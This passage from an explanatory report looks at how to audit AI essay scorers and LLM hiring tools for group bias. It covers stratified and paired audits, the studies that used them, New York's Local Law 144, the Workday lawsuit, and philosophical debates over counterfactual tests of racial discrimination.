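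Auditors can also get an interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws essays at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the same size. It does this thousands of times, recalculates the result for each new sample, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Kucia and colleagues used this method to find how many essays they needed before the interval for a model's mean signed error excluded zero. Five were often enough when a model scored grammar harshly. For Llama's error of about −0.05 on ASAP 2.0, they needed 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

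Those figures are for a model's average error over all writers. Comparing two groups takes more essays because both groups' averages are uncertain. If the groups are equal in size and their errors vary by similar amounts, detecting a gap between them takes about four times as many essays in total as detecting an overall error of the same size. An audit of a few hundred essays can therefore miss a gap that would matter across a school district.

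### Essays at the same level

Some scorers rarely give extreme scores, which affects groups differently if one group writes more very good or very weak essays. In the ETS test of GPT-4o, according to The Hechinger Report, human raters gave 732 essays a perfect 6 and GPT-4o gave only three. Asian American students had the highest average human scores, so they probably lost more from this than other students. That might explain some of their extra penalty of about 0.2 points. An auditor can check this by comparing essays from different groups that got the same human score.

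Gayed (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*. He tested Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that he had trained further on 480 human-scored essays. He used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 by native speakers of each of eleven languages. The public data give each essay's human score only as a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5).

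The scorer's overall agreement with the human bands was similar for every language, from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers. But these figures depend partly on how well each group writes. The scorer put 84.9% of medium essays in the right band but only 57.6% of low ones. Of the essays by Arabic speakers, 26.9% were low, compared with 1.4% of those by German speakers. Overall agreement could therefore differ between languages even if the scorer treated every essay alike.

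Within the bands, Gayed found large differences that the overall figures had hidden:

| First language | Overall agreement | Agreement on medium essays | Agreement on high essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Japanese | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

The scorer tended to give German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers in the same band. This made it more accurate on German speakers' high essays and less accurate on their medium ones, so the differences largely cancelled in the overall figure. Speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) scored above speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese in every band, by 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The scorer put 52% of the European-language writers' low essays in a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian writers'.

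The imbalance in the 480 training essays does not seem to explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost the same number, 56 and 52, yet the scorer placed Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed considers two other explanations. The scorer may respond to features of a first language that should not affect the score, or the essays may differ in quality within a band. A medium essay can deserve anything from 2.5 to 3.5, and most of the German speakers' medium essays may be near the top of that range.

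Gayed's figures give the second explanation some support. Ranking the eleven languages by their share of high essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by how far the scorer placed them above or below their band averages (rank correlation about 0.96). Real differences within the bands would produce this pattern, because a group with many high essays probably also has many that only just missed the high band. But unfair scoring could also produce it, if speakers of languages closer to English both write better English and use phrasing that the scorer overrates. Exact human scores would help separate the two explanations, but the public data do not include them.

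An older program erred in the opposite direction for some of the same groups. The Hechinger Report describes a 2012 study in which e-rater, an ETS scoring system, gave TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher scores than human raters did, possibly because some students had memorised well-structured paragraphs that human raters could tell were off topic. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a gap in one scorer will have the same direction in another.

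### Guesses about the writer's background

In Yang and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, the larger errors for non-native writers appeared in the essays whose writers it had classified correctly. For those essays, R² was 0.020 for squared errors, 0.055 for signed errors and 0.093 for signed errors after accounting for the human score. None of these measures was statistically significant for the other essays. GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 4% to 13% of essays on each topic, and gender gaps were close to zero.

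The researchers gave the groups equal weight, so an R² of 0.055 corresponds to a difference in mean signed error of nearly half a standard deviation. But they do not say whether they subtracted the human score from GPT-4o's or the reverse, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o overrated or underrated the non-native writers. The pattern also varied by topic. On distance learning, which two-thirds of the non-native writers wrote about, GPT-4o's average miss was 0.17 points larger for the non-native writers it recognised than for the native writers it recognised. On mandatory extracurricular activities, it was 0.19 points smaller.

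GPT-4o could also have produced these results without using any guess about the writer. It guessed wrongly or gave no answer for roughly 1,000 essays, but the sample had only 561 non-native writers, so it must have mistaken several hundred native speakers for non-native ones. Suppose it makes larger errors on essays that look non-native, whoever wrote them. Among its correct guesses, those essays are by non-native writers, so non-native writers have larger errors. The gap should shrink or reverse among its wrong guesses, because there the essays that look non-native are by native speakers. The small reversal that Yang and colleagues found fits this explanation, but GPT-4o may still score writers differently once it identifies their background.

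### Open and closed models

In *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?*, Oketch, Lalor and colleagues (2025) compared group errors across eight models. Three were closed models from OpenAI, and five were open models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, whose weights anyone can download. They used 2,466 essays from the Cambridge First Certificate, an exam for learners of English. They gave each model three essays with their human scores before it scored the rest. They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's score from the human one, so a positive error means the model scored the essay lower than the human did.

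The researchers compared writers aged 25 or under with older writers, and Asian writers with all others, controlling for essay type and specific task. For most essay types, the models' errors were nearly the same for both groups. On commentaries and suggestions, some models had gaps of up to 5%, which the researchers consider mild. Open models did no worse than closed ones.

Scores can be inaccurate even when the gaps between groups are small. Across these essays and a larger American collection, GPT-4's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.16 on the same scale from 0 to 1, about three times the largest group gap. Differences within the broad groups may also have gone unnoticed. In Gayed's study, the scorer placed Hindi speakers well above the average for their band and Korean speakers well below it, and a single Asian category would have averaged the two together.

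Oketch and colleagues also did not compare essays with the same human score. A gap in their results could therefore come from how the models treat a group's writing, from the human raters, or from a difference in how well the two groups write. A gap near zero could also result from two effects that cancel each other.

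## What a paired audit misses

A paired gap of zero means only that the group marker made no difference on average, so the system can still harm a group. It may respond to signs of group membership elsewhere in the input. It may be so poor at judging quality that it rates almost everyone alike. The harm may also arise before or after the step the auditor tests, for example in who applies for a job.

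### Group information elsewhere in the input

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had LLMs rate real applications for teaching jobs. They obtained 1,373 applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Of these applicants, 45% were Black, 39% white and 10% Hispanic, and 67% were women. For each applicant, the model received a job description, the résumé and an interview transcript, and gave a rating from 1 (definitely do not hire) to 5 (definitely hire).

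The researchers first compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. The impact ratios depended on the rating an applicant needed to advance. When applicants needed a 5, women advanced more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When they needed at least a 4, white applicants advanced more often, and men and women advanced at nearly equal rates. When they needed at least a 3, all the groups advanced at nearly equal rates. With 801 applicants, these estimates were imprecise, and the researchers could not tell from them whether the model favoured a group or that group's applicants were better qualified.

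To separate the two explanations, Gaebler and colleagues ran a paired audit. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two sexes and four races, and changed the name, title and pronouns to match. They also replaced the applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, and removed details such as a reference to a husband. When they asked the models to identify the applicant's race and sex, the answers in most cases matched the intended race and sex more than 90% of the time.

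The preprint covers eight models, and the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), covers eleven. The models generally rated women slightly above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly above white ones. These gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest changes at the highest thresholds. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or moved the job to a mostly white district in West Virginia. The researchers suspect that developers' attempts to correct bias late in training caused the pattern, but they did not test this. That explanation would fit the reversal that Gao and colleagues found between model generations.

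The researchers then blinded the real applications by removing names, pronouns and other obvious markers, and had the models rate them again. If these markers had caused most of the differences between the groups, the impact ratios should have moved towards 1, but they changed relatively little. Either the applicants differed in ways that mattered for the job, or the models responded to group information that blinding had left in the text.

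The blinded applications still contained clues to race and sex. A past job may be much more common among women, for example, and the way someone speaks in an interview may suggest race. Gaebler and colleagues converted each application into a list of numbers that represents its content, and trained a simple statistical model to predict race and sex from those numbers. The model did about as well with the blinded applications as with the originals. They conclude that LLMs can accurately infer an applicant's group from blinded materials, but they did not ask the LLMs to do so, and their test does not show that the LLMs used this information in their ratings.

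Software that deletes names will pass a name-swap audit whatever else it does. Suppose the software removes the name and then scores the remaining text with some rule g:

score = g(application without the name).

Once the name is removed, the two versions in a pair are identical, so g gives them the same score, apart from random variation, even if it takes points off for a women's college or a gap in employment after childbirth. The auditor would correctly conclude that the name has no effect, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that the system treats the groups equally.

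For example, suppose a system takes 0.1 points off for a Black name and 0.4 points off for a degree from a historically Black college. A quarter of the Black applicants have such a degree and none of the white ones do. If the two groups are equally qualified, then

difference in average scores = 0.1 + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.2 points.

A name-swap audit finds only the 0.1-point gap caused by names. If the employer then deletes names, the paired gap falls to zero, but Black applicants still score 0.1 points lower. The auditor could detect this remaining gap by swapping colleges too, but would first have to suspect that colleges matter. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) lists other features that can stand in for a protected characteristic, including graduation year, zip code and continuous employment. Illinois has prohibited employers from using zip codes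 this way in AI hiring decisions since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) measured how much of a disparity can remain after the decisions that a paired audit flags are corrected. Barach trained a simple model on census records to predict which people earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance a candidate. The model advanced women at 0.078 times the rate of men, a figure known as the impact ratio. When Barach neutralised the model's markers for sex, race and age and corrected every decision that changed, the ratio rose to 0.449. Education, working hours and type of employer accounted for the rest of the gap, since they also differ between men and women. Some of the remaining gap reflects the data,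 in which women were 0.36 times as likely as men to earn more than $50,000.

Blinding seems to work better in tests by Rozado, described in a Manhattan Institute press release (2026). The disparities shrank greatly or disappeared when Rozado removed cues such as explicit gender or ethnicity fields. This may be consistent with the Texas results, because deleting a field removes any effect of that field, but real applicants differ in much more than stated sex or ethnicity. Rozado acknowledges that names can still act as signals, and recommends checking outcomes by group even after concealing them.

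### Systems that cannot judge quality

A system can do well on a paired audit and still be useless for choosing between applicants. A system that gives every application the same score has a paired gap of zero, a flip rate of zero and an impact ratio of 1. A system that decides by coin toss has an expected gap of zero, an impact ratio close to 1 and a flip rate of 50%, which is the same as its noise floor.

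Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, looked for this problem in 13 model variants from the free versions of eight AI platforms. Webster wrote a strong résumé for the job of finance director, a moderate one for human resources manager and a weak one for senior vice president in a bank card company's fraud division. Three recruiters confirmed this order, with average scores of 76, 55 and 33. Each résumé appeared under 18 names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men and women, and once with the name removed. The models rated each named version three times on a scale of 1 to 100.

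The fast version of xAI's Grok model looked fair on the finance and HR résumés, where every group's average rating was the same as that of the version without a name. On the weak résumé, named versions averaged 0.6 to 4.8 points lower than the unnamed one, depending on the group.

Webster then had the models rate each unnamed résumé for the two jobs it was not written for. For the HR job, GPT-4o gave the HR résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Across all the combinations, Webster estimates that the match between résumé and job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and none of the variation in Grok's.

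In another test, Grok and GPT-4o scored two résumés for a finance director job. Both résumés were from service workers with no experience in finance. One was well written, and the other was full of financial terms in contexts that made no sense, such as a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok gave the first résumé 15 and the second 92. GPT-4o gave both low scores.

Grok was somewhat sensitive to quality, since all 13 variants distinguished the three original résumés when they rated each for its own job. It seems to have relied heavily on vocabulary. Webster also reports that Grok's ratings had very poor reliability, but that statistic can be low simply because a model gives almost every version the same score. The study is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because it has one author, three main résumés and consumer models from 2025, but it shows that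 an auditor could mistake a model like this for a fair one.

Auditors can guard against this by adding pairs that differ in quality instead of group, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with stronger and weaker résumés. If the stronger version does not score clearly higher, a paired gap of zero is little reason to trust the system. A stratified accuracy audit would also expose the problem, though perhaps only as low accuracy rather than a gap between groups, because a system can be equally bad at judging both. Gaebler and colleagues checked only informally whether their model could judge applicants well. The applicants it rated highest generally had more experience and gave more polished answers, but the researchers had no labels to compare the ratings with.

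### Harm outside the comparison

Models sometimes fail to give a judgement that an auditor can compare. In the Texas study, Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, gave unusable responses 25.7% of the time. This rate was higher for Asian names (by 6.3 percentage points) and Black names (by 1.5 points) than for white names. It was also 1.5 points higher for women than for men. None of the other ten models failed in more than 1.7% of cases.

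An auditor who drops failed responses and compares the remaining ratings will miss the higher failure rate for Asian applicants. If the employer also drops applicants whose responses failed, and half of those with usable ratings advance, the extra failures alone would lower Asian applicants' chance of advancing by about three percentage points. A paired audit can detect this harm if the auditor counts a failure as an outcome.

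Errors in preparing the input are harder to detect. Gaebler and colleagues transcribed the interviews with automatic speech recognition. If the software garbled one group's answers more often, the same errors would appear in all eight versions of an application, so comparing the versions would not reveal them. The audit also excluded the 572 applications that lacked a résumé or an interview.

A paired audit of ratings also can't detect that some people never saw the job advertisement, because it tests a later stage of hiring. Illinois regulators have circulated draft rules that would require employers to give notice when they use AI to target job advertisements or screen résumés. An auditor would have to test the advertising system separately, and then check whether recruiters treat applicants with the same score alike.

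### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and Local Law 144

American employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that an employer treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group, even if nobody intended it to. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

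A paired audit is closest to a test for disparate treatment, because it shows whether the marker itself changes the decision, though it cannot show what anyone intended. Evidence of disparate impact usually starts with a comparison of selection rates, such as the impact ratio. A stratified accuracy audit is relevant to the employer's defence because it tests whether the system's scores match, in each group, the quality they are supposed to measure.

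New York City's Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first law of its kind in the country, requires only the impact ratio. Employers who use automated tools to classify or recommend candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the ratios by race and sex every year, and must publish them. The ratio measures neither accuracy nor a paired gap. Suppose three tools each screen 100 Black and 100 white applicants:

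| Tool | Qualified (Black / white) | Selected (Black / white) | Impact ratio | Paired gap | Accuracy (Black / white) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone a 40% chance | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 0 | 52% / 52% |
| Selects exactly the qualified applicants | 30 / 40 | 30 / 40 | 0.75 | 0 | 100% / 100% |
| Selects the qualified applicants, but rejects one in five of those with Black names | 50 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 1.00 | 9 points | 90% / 100% |

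The third tool would reject 18 of the 90 qualified applications, or 9% of all 200 applications, only when they carried a Black name. Its impact ratio is still a perfect 1.00, because the Black applicants were better qualified and the penalty offset that advantage. The second tool makes no errors and is unaffected by names, but has the worst ratio of the three.

A ratio of 0.75 also fails the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which the U.S. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) treats ratios of 0.8 or less as a warning sign. In the Texas study, almost all of the eleven models would have raised concerns under this rule at some hiring threshold. An employer could therefore change a tool's ratio by changing the threshold, without changing any scores.

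Local Law 144 has been in effect since July 2023. Gaebler and colleagues note that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, that employers decide whether it covers them, and that employers published only nineteen audits in the first six months. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported significant gaps in enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, though its forecast is about the agency's work in general.

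### The Workday case

The choice of measure matters in the lawsuit Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants, and the plaintiffs argue that its AI tools disadvantage people by race, sex, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin has dismissed their claims of intentional discrimination but let their disparate impact claims proceed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. A 2025 executive order opposed the use of disparate impact in EEOC cases, but private plaintiffs still rely on it, as lawyers explain on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

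The court had already given preliminary approval for older applicants across the country to bring their age claims together. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on all four grounds (Hoff, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, 2026). On 10 November Workday urged the court not to let them proceed as a group, arguing that they could not show the tools had affected them all in the same way (Hoff, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026).

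The plaintiffs' experts say that rejection rates for Black applicants differ from what would be expected by more than 18 standard deviations, and those for women by more than 15. If the calculations are right, chance is not a plausible explanation. But the number of standard deviations does not measure the size of a disparity, because it also grows with the number of applicants. With 560,000 applicants in each group, rejection rates of 90% and 91% would be about 18 standard deviations apart. The number also does not show whether the groups differed in their qualifications or in the jobs they applied for, and Workday argues that outcomes depend on such differences.

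Workday also says its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. A name-swap audit could support that statement, at least for names. It would not settle the remaining claims, because software that never uses a name can still reject one group more often.

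## What a name or dialect changes besides the group

A paired audit can also mislead when it finds a gap. The auditor changes a name and attributes the difference in scores to race or sex, but a name also suggests class, age or country of birth, and a change of dialect alters the text itself. The auditor can read the gap as an effect of group membership only by assuming that the name or dialect affects the output solely through the group the system infers from it.

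Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, gives a precise version of this assumption for experiments on human decision-makers, and it carries over to AI systems. Let z be the race that the decision-maker perceives and v everything else it infers about the person, such as class or nationality. If the Black-marked version of an input produces the perceptions z₁ and v₁, and the white-marked version z₀ and v₀, then

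paired gap = average of [score(z₁, v₁) − score(z₀, v₀)].

This formula already assumes that the marker's wording affects the decision only through what the decision-maker infers from it. To attribute the whole gap to perceived race, the auditor must also assume that v₁ and v₀ are the same. Using names as the marker mainly risks violating the second assumption, while using dialect risks violating both.

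### What names suggest

The sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found in surveys that Americans more readily recognise a Black name as Black when it is common among the children of less educated mothers. An auditor who picks the most recognisable names may therefore also pick names that suggest a lower class. Hispanic names can suggest immigration as well. Leavitt uses ratings that Elder and Hayes collected, in which people judged Hispanic first names markedly more foreign and somewhat more working-class than white ones. An employer who turns down an applicant called Josué might be reacting to his ethnicity or to a guess that he needs a work visa.

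That guess is part of the effect of ethnicity if the employer recognises the name as Hispanic and infers from this that Josué is foreign. If the name simply sounds foreign, the effect is separate. Leavitt considers it impossible to tell the two apart from data, because the order of events is inside the employer's head.

LLMs pick up such associations too. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile came in six versions, with names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman. When the researchers asked what the names conveyed, they recovered the intended race almost perfectly, but perceived socioeconomic status varied with it. They therefore treat any disparity as a response to everything a name conveys.

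This makes their main hiring result hard to interpret. In all four hiring tests where the names had a statistically reliable effect, white men's names scored lowest, by 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs. If a model associated the white names with better-off applicants and favoured such applicants, the class signal would have hidden part of a larger racial effect. If it favoured applicants who seemed disadvantaged, class might explain some or all of the gap.

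Morla and colleagues also correct an error of their own that is easy to make with more than two versions. They had divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores by the difference between two runs of the same input, and had taken the resulting ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity. But six random scores have a wider spread, on average, than two. With normally distributed noise, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if names had no effect. The noise floor therefore has to be measured from as many runs of the same input as there are versions.

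An auditor can limit what a name suggests about an attribute by stating that attribute outright. The political scientists Butler and Broockman sent requests to American state legislators under Black and white names, and they stated the sender's party in some of the requests so that legislators had less reason to guess it from the name. Similarly, an auditor testing an AI system that screens applicants could state in every version of an application that the applicant is a citizen. This only helps with attributes the auditor has thought of, and only if the system relies on the statement rather than the name.

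### Four markers for the same race

If a paired audit measured how a system treats a group, different markers for that group should give similar results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). The prompts asked for advice on whether to see a doctor, what starting salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered with a yes, a no or a dollar figure.

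The researchers marked race in four ways:

- a note that gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone, from one of three lists
- a note that stated the user's race, sex or both
- an earlier conversation between an AI system and a real person from the group
- a translation of the request into African American Language, which GPT-5 nano produced and a native speaker reviewed.

They marked sex in the same ways, apart from dialect.

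For each prompt, the researchers recorded how far each marker moved the answer from the model's answer without a marker, then checked whether different markers moved the same answers. The three lists of names had almost no names in common, but their effects had an average correlation of about 0.99. Names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84, and earlier conversations correlated with the other types at about 0.7. Dialect correlated least with the other types, at 0.49. Changing the type of marker altered the models' behaviour more than changing the race. Black and white versions of the same type correlated at 0.98, while different types of marker for the same race correlated at 0.66.

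The measured bias also changed with the marker. Results for Black and white users were usually close to parity when the marker was a name or an earlier conversation, but often not when it was dialect or an explicit statement. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with some markers, and white users with others. Tonneau and colleagues found at least one such reversal for race in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and for sex also in eight, counting only pairs of markers whose 95% intervals did not overlap.

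They also compared each marker with the direction most markers indicated for the same model and task. Individual markers pointed the other way in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for sex. The researchers conclude that an audit with one marker would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That somewhat overstates the finding, because the majority direction is not a ground truth. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine combinations, but the dialect result may be the most relevant one for users who write in African American Language.

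One possible reason for the disagreement is that the models often did not infer race from the marker. When asked whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race, Llama and GPT-5.2 recognised over 99% of the explicit statements. For names that suggested a Black user, Llama answered "Black" in 5% to 11% of cases, depending on the list, and GPT-5.2 did so in 9% to 36%. In the Texas hiring study by Gaebler and colleagues, which used full names in long applications, models usually identified the intended race more than 90% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues, by contrast, used only first names and allowed the answer "unknown". A near-zero gap for names in their data is therefore weak evidence about how the models treat people they identify as Black.

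Leavitt's framework includes a correction for markers that often go unnoticed:

effect where the marker is noticed = paired gap ÷ share of inputs in which it changes the perceived race.

If swapping names lowers the average score by 0.02 points but changes the perceived race in only a fifth of the inputs, the average effect in those inputs is 0.02 divided by one-fifth, or 0.10 points. This correction is valid only if the swap changes nothing in the other four-fifths, including the perceived class, and no name has the opposite of its intended effect.

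OLMo 2 never answered "Black" for a prompt in African American Language, so the share in the formula is zero. Yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. Its average outcomes for the dialect version were 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 times those for standard English in the three tasks. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that dialect can change a model's behaviour through its linguistic form, without any measurable guess about race. An auditor who attributed this disparity to OLMo 2's associations with Black people would have no direct evidence for it.

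### What dialect changes

Translating a text into African American Language changes its grammar and vocabulary, and often its formality. The translation can also suggest a region, and it may be less familiar to a model that learned mostly from standard English. The dialect does not identify race reliably, since many Black Americans do not speak it and some speakers are not Black.

The dialect versions also scored as easier to read on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates a school grade from the length of sentences and words. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. With the prompt and the marked and inferred race held constant, a text one grade harder made OLMo 2 more likely to answer yes to a legal question, by 3.7 percentage points, and Llama less likely, by 2.3 points. The race that the model inferred predicted the answers in seven of the nine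 combinations, and usually had a larger effect than the race that the researchers had marked.

Valentin Hofmann and co-authors faced the same problem of separating race from wording in a well-known experiment published in 2024. They gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American Language and in standard English, some of them matched in meaning, and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models matched the writers of the dialect texts with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal cases. The newer models described Black people in largely favourable terms when asked about them directly, so an audit that only stated race would have missed the bias against the dialect.

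A study by Tonneau and colleagues, with Hofmann as a senior author, shows that GPT-5.2 still responds differently to dialect than to other markers. The study's advice questions differ too much from Hofmann's job and trial questions to show whether the older penalties persist. It also compares dialect only with standard English, so its results cannot separate a reaction to Black speech from a reaction to non-standard English in general. Tonneau and colleagues left out white dialects because these would bring their own associations with region and class. Hofmann and co-authors did test Appalachian English and text with added errors as controls, and reported that a general aversion to dialects or non-standard text could not explain the stereotypes.

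The remedy depends on whether the model is reacting to the user's race or to their grammar, because hiding race will not help if the model is reacting to grammar. The cause may hardly matter to a person who writes in African American Language, since the system gives them different answers either way. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several markers that people really use, reporting the result for each one instead of an average, and checking what else each marker changes. More realistic markers usually change more things besides race, so a bare statement of race isolates race best but resembles real use least.

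### The objection to holding everything else equal

Two legal and philosophical scholars, Issa Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu, question the search for a marker that changes race alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the common view that researchers detect discrimination by measuring what happens when otherwise identical people differ in race. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who try to answer the objection, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

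1. A decision-maker directly discriminates against a person by race only if her race causes the worse treatment.
2. In a causal model, race can be a cause only if it is possible to change race separately from the other features in the model.
3. Race is a social category, and features such as names, schools and neighbourhoods are part of what it consists of. Changing race therefore means changing some of them too.
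4. So causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. On a "thin" view, a person's race depends only on ancestry and appearance, and everything else is correlated with it. On the "thick" view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold, social position is also part of race. On this view, a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, means something different on a résumé with the name Greg than on one with the name Jamal, so an auditor who gives both men the degree has not compared the same applicant in two races.

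Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, extend the argument to perceptions, using the example of a prosecutor who reads an arrest file. Researchers usually hold the arrestee's criminal record and income constant and change only the perceived race. If perceiving someone as Black already involves beliefs about such things, holding them constant removes part of the effect the researchers say they are measuring. Researchers can defend this choice by arguing that a prosecutor should treat people with the same record alike. But the comparison then depends on a moral view about fair treatment, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend. They do not claim that tests for discrimination are impossible.

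*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) applies similar reasoning to algorithms. In its example, an applicant named Nora hears that she would have received a loan if she had not been Latina. Checking this requires deciding which features a non-Latina Nora would share with the real one, and different choices can give contradictory answers.

Leavitt accepts that a race can include many associated features but denies that this rules out comparing a white person with a Black person arrested in the same poor, mostly Black neighbourhood. Most accounts of race base membership on real or presumed descent, so a white person arrested there is still white, even if few white arrestees fit that description.

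The audit's raw result also holds even if the objection is right. In the earlier example of résumé software that takes off 0.1 points for a Black name and 0.4 for a degree from a historically Black college, a name-swap audit correctly finds that the name lowers the score by 0.1 points. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this number alone does not establish discrimination, because calling an action discrimination both describes and condemns it. A finding of discrimination also needs an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of how employers should treat people given those categories. An auditor who leaves out the college penalty needs the same account and theory to justify that choice.

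### Treating the perceived signal as the cause

One reply, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is to treat the decision-maker's perception of race as the cause, rather than race itself. On this view, the software's 0.1-point gap is an effect of perceived race if the software associates the names with Black and white applicants and with nothing else. This fits audit studies well, since auditors aren't trying to find out how an applicant would have fared after living a whole life as a member of another race.

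Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, finds the proposal too narrow because it ties a claim of discrimination to a particular person and the moment that person first perceives race. An audit of callbacks can reveal discrimination even if nobody knows who read the résumé. Weinberger instead treats the name as a signal of race that the auditor can change without changing the person's race. The 0.1-point gap is then evidence of racial discrimination if there is a good argument that the names differ only in what they convey about race.

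For an AI audit, this version is more practical because nobody has to establish what a model "perceives". But the results for names and dialect show that its condition is hard to meet. Weinberger also concentrates on cases in which somebody detects a person's race, and says less about the college penalty, which could disadvantage Black applicants even if the software never detected anyone's race.

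Mossé and colleagues object that the same problem arises again under both proposals. If race consists partly of names and schools, then perceiving race also involves perceiving those features. Weinberger could call all of them signals of race rather than parts of it, but race would then consist of little besides ancestry and appearance, which amounts to rejecting the thick view without answering it.

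### Race at a higher level of description

Mossé and colleagues propose describing race and its parts in two separate models. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. When it pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Redness can be a cause even though changing red to blue always changes the shade too, because red is a more general description of crimson and scarlet. Similarly, race could be a general description of many detailed features, and an auditor who changes a name would change race by changing one of its parts.

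This works if the detailed changes have the same effects. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, its behaviour would depend on the shade, and "red" would be a poor explanation. Mossé and colleagues call this requirement causal consistency and allow it to hold approximately. For race, it means changing Greg to Jamal should affect an application about as much as changing Harvard to Howard.

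The example software fails this test because the penalty is 0.1 points for the name and 0.4 for the college. An auditor would have to decide how to combine the two penalties before reporting a single effect of race, and that is partly a moral decision. The findings of Tonneau and colleagues suggest that real models can fail the test too. When two markers for the same race shift a model's advice in opposite directions, it makes little sense to speak of the effect of race on that model, although the effects of a name or a dialect are still real.

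Consistency would not determine which features to change, either. Mossé and colleagues imagine an audit in which a man and a woman apply for the same job, both wearing make-up and skirts to keep everything else equal. An employer who rejected only the man might be enforcing a rule about how men should dress. Whether such a test reveals sex discrimination depends on whether the two applicants deserve the same treatment, which the causal model does not determine.

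### Letting linked features change

Another reply is to work out which other features should change along with a person's group. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, imagine a bank that uses software to decide on loans from an applicant's salary and account balance. The software rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. It isn't given her sex or name, so a paired audit that changed either would find no gap.

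Alvarez and Ruggieri test a bank's decisions for discrimination using a causal model of how sex affects salary and savings. They use one woman's real figures to estimate the personal factors that the model leaves unexplained. They then keep those factors fixed, change her sex, and recalculate, which gives her male counterpart a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. The test compares the bank's decisions on a group of women similar to her with its decisions on a group of men similar to him. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with women and men who had roughly her salary and savings. In two case studies, one with synthetic data and one with real data, the new test detected more cases of possible discrimination than the ordinary one.

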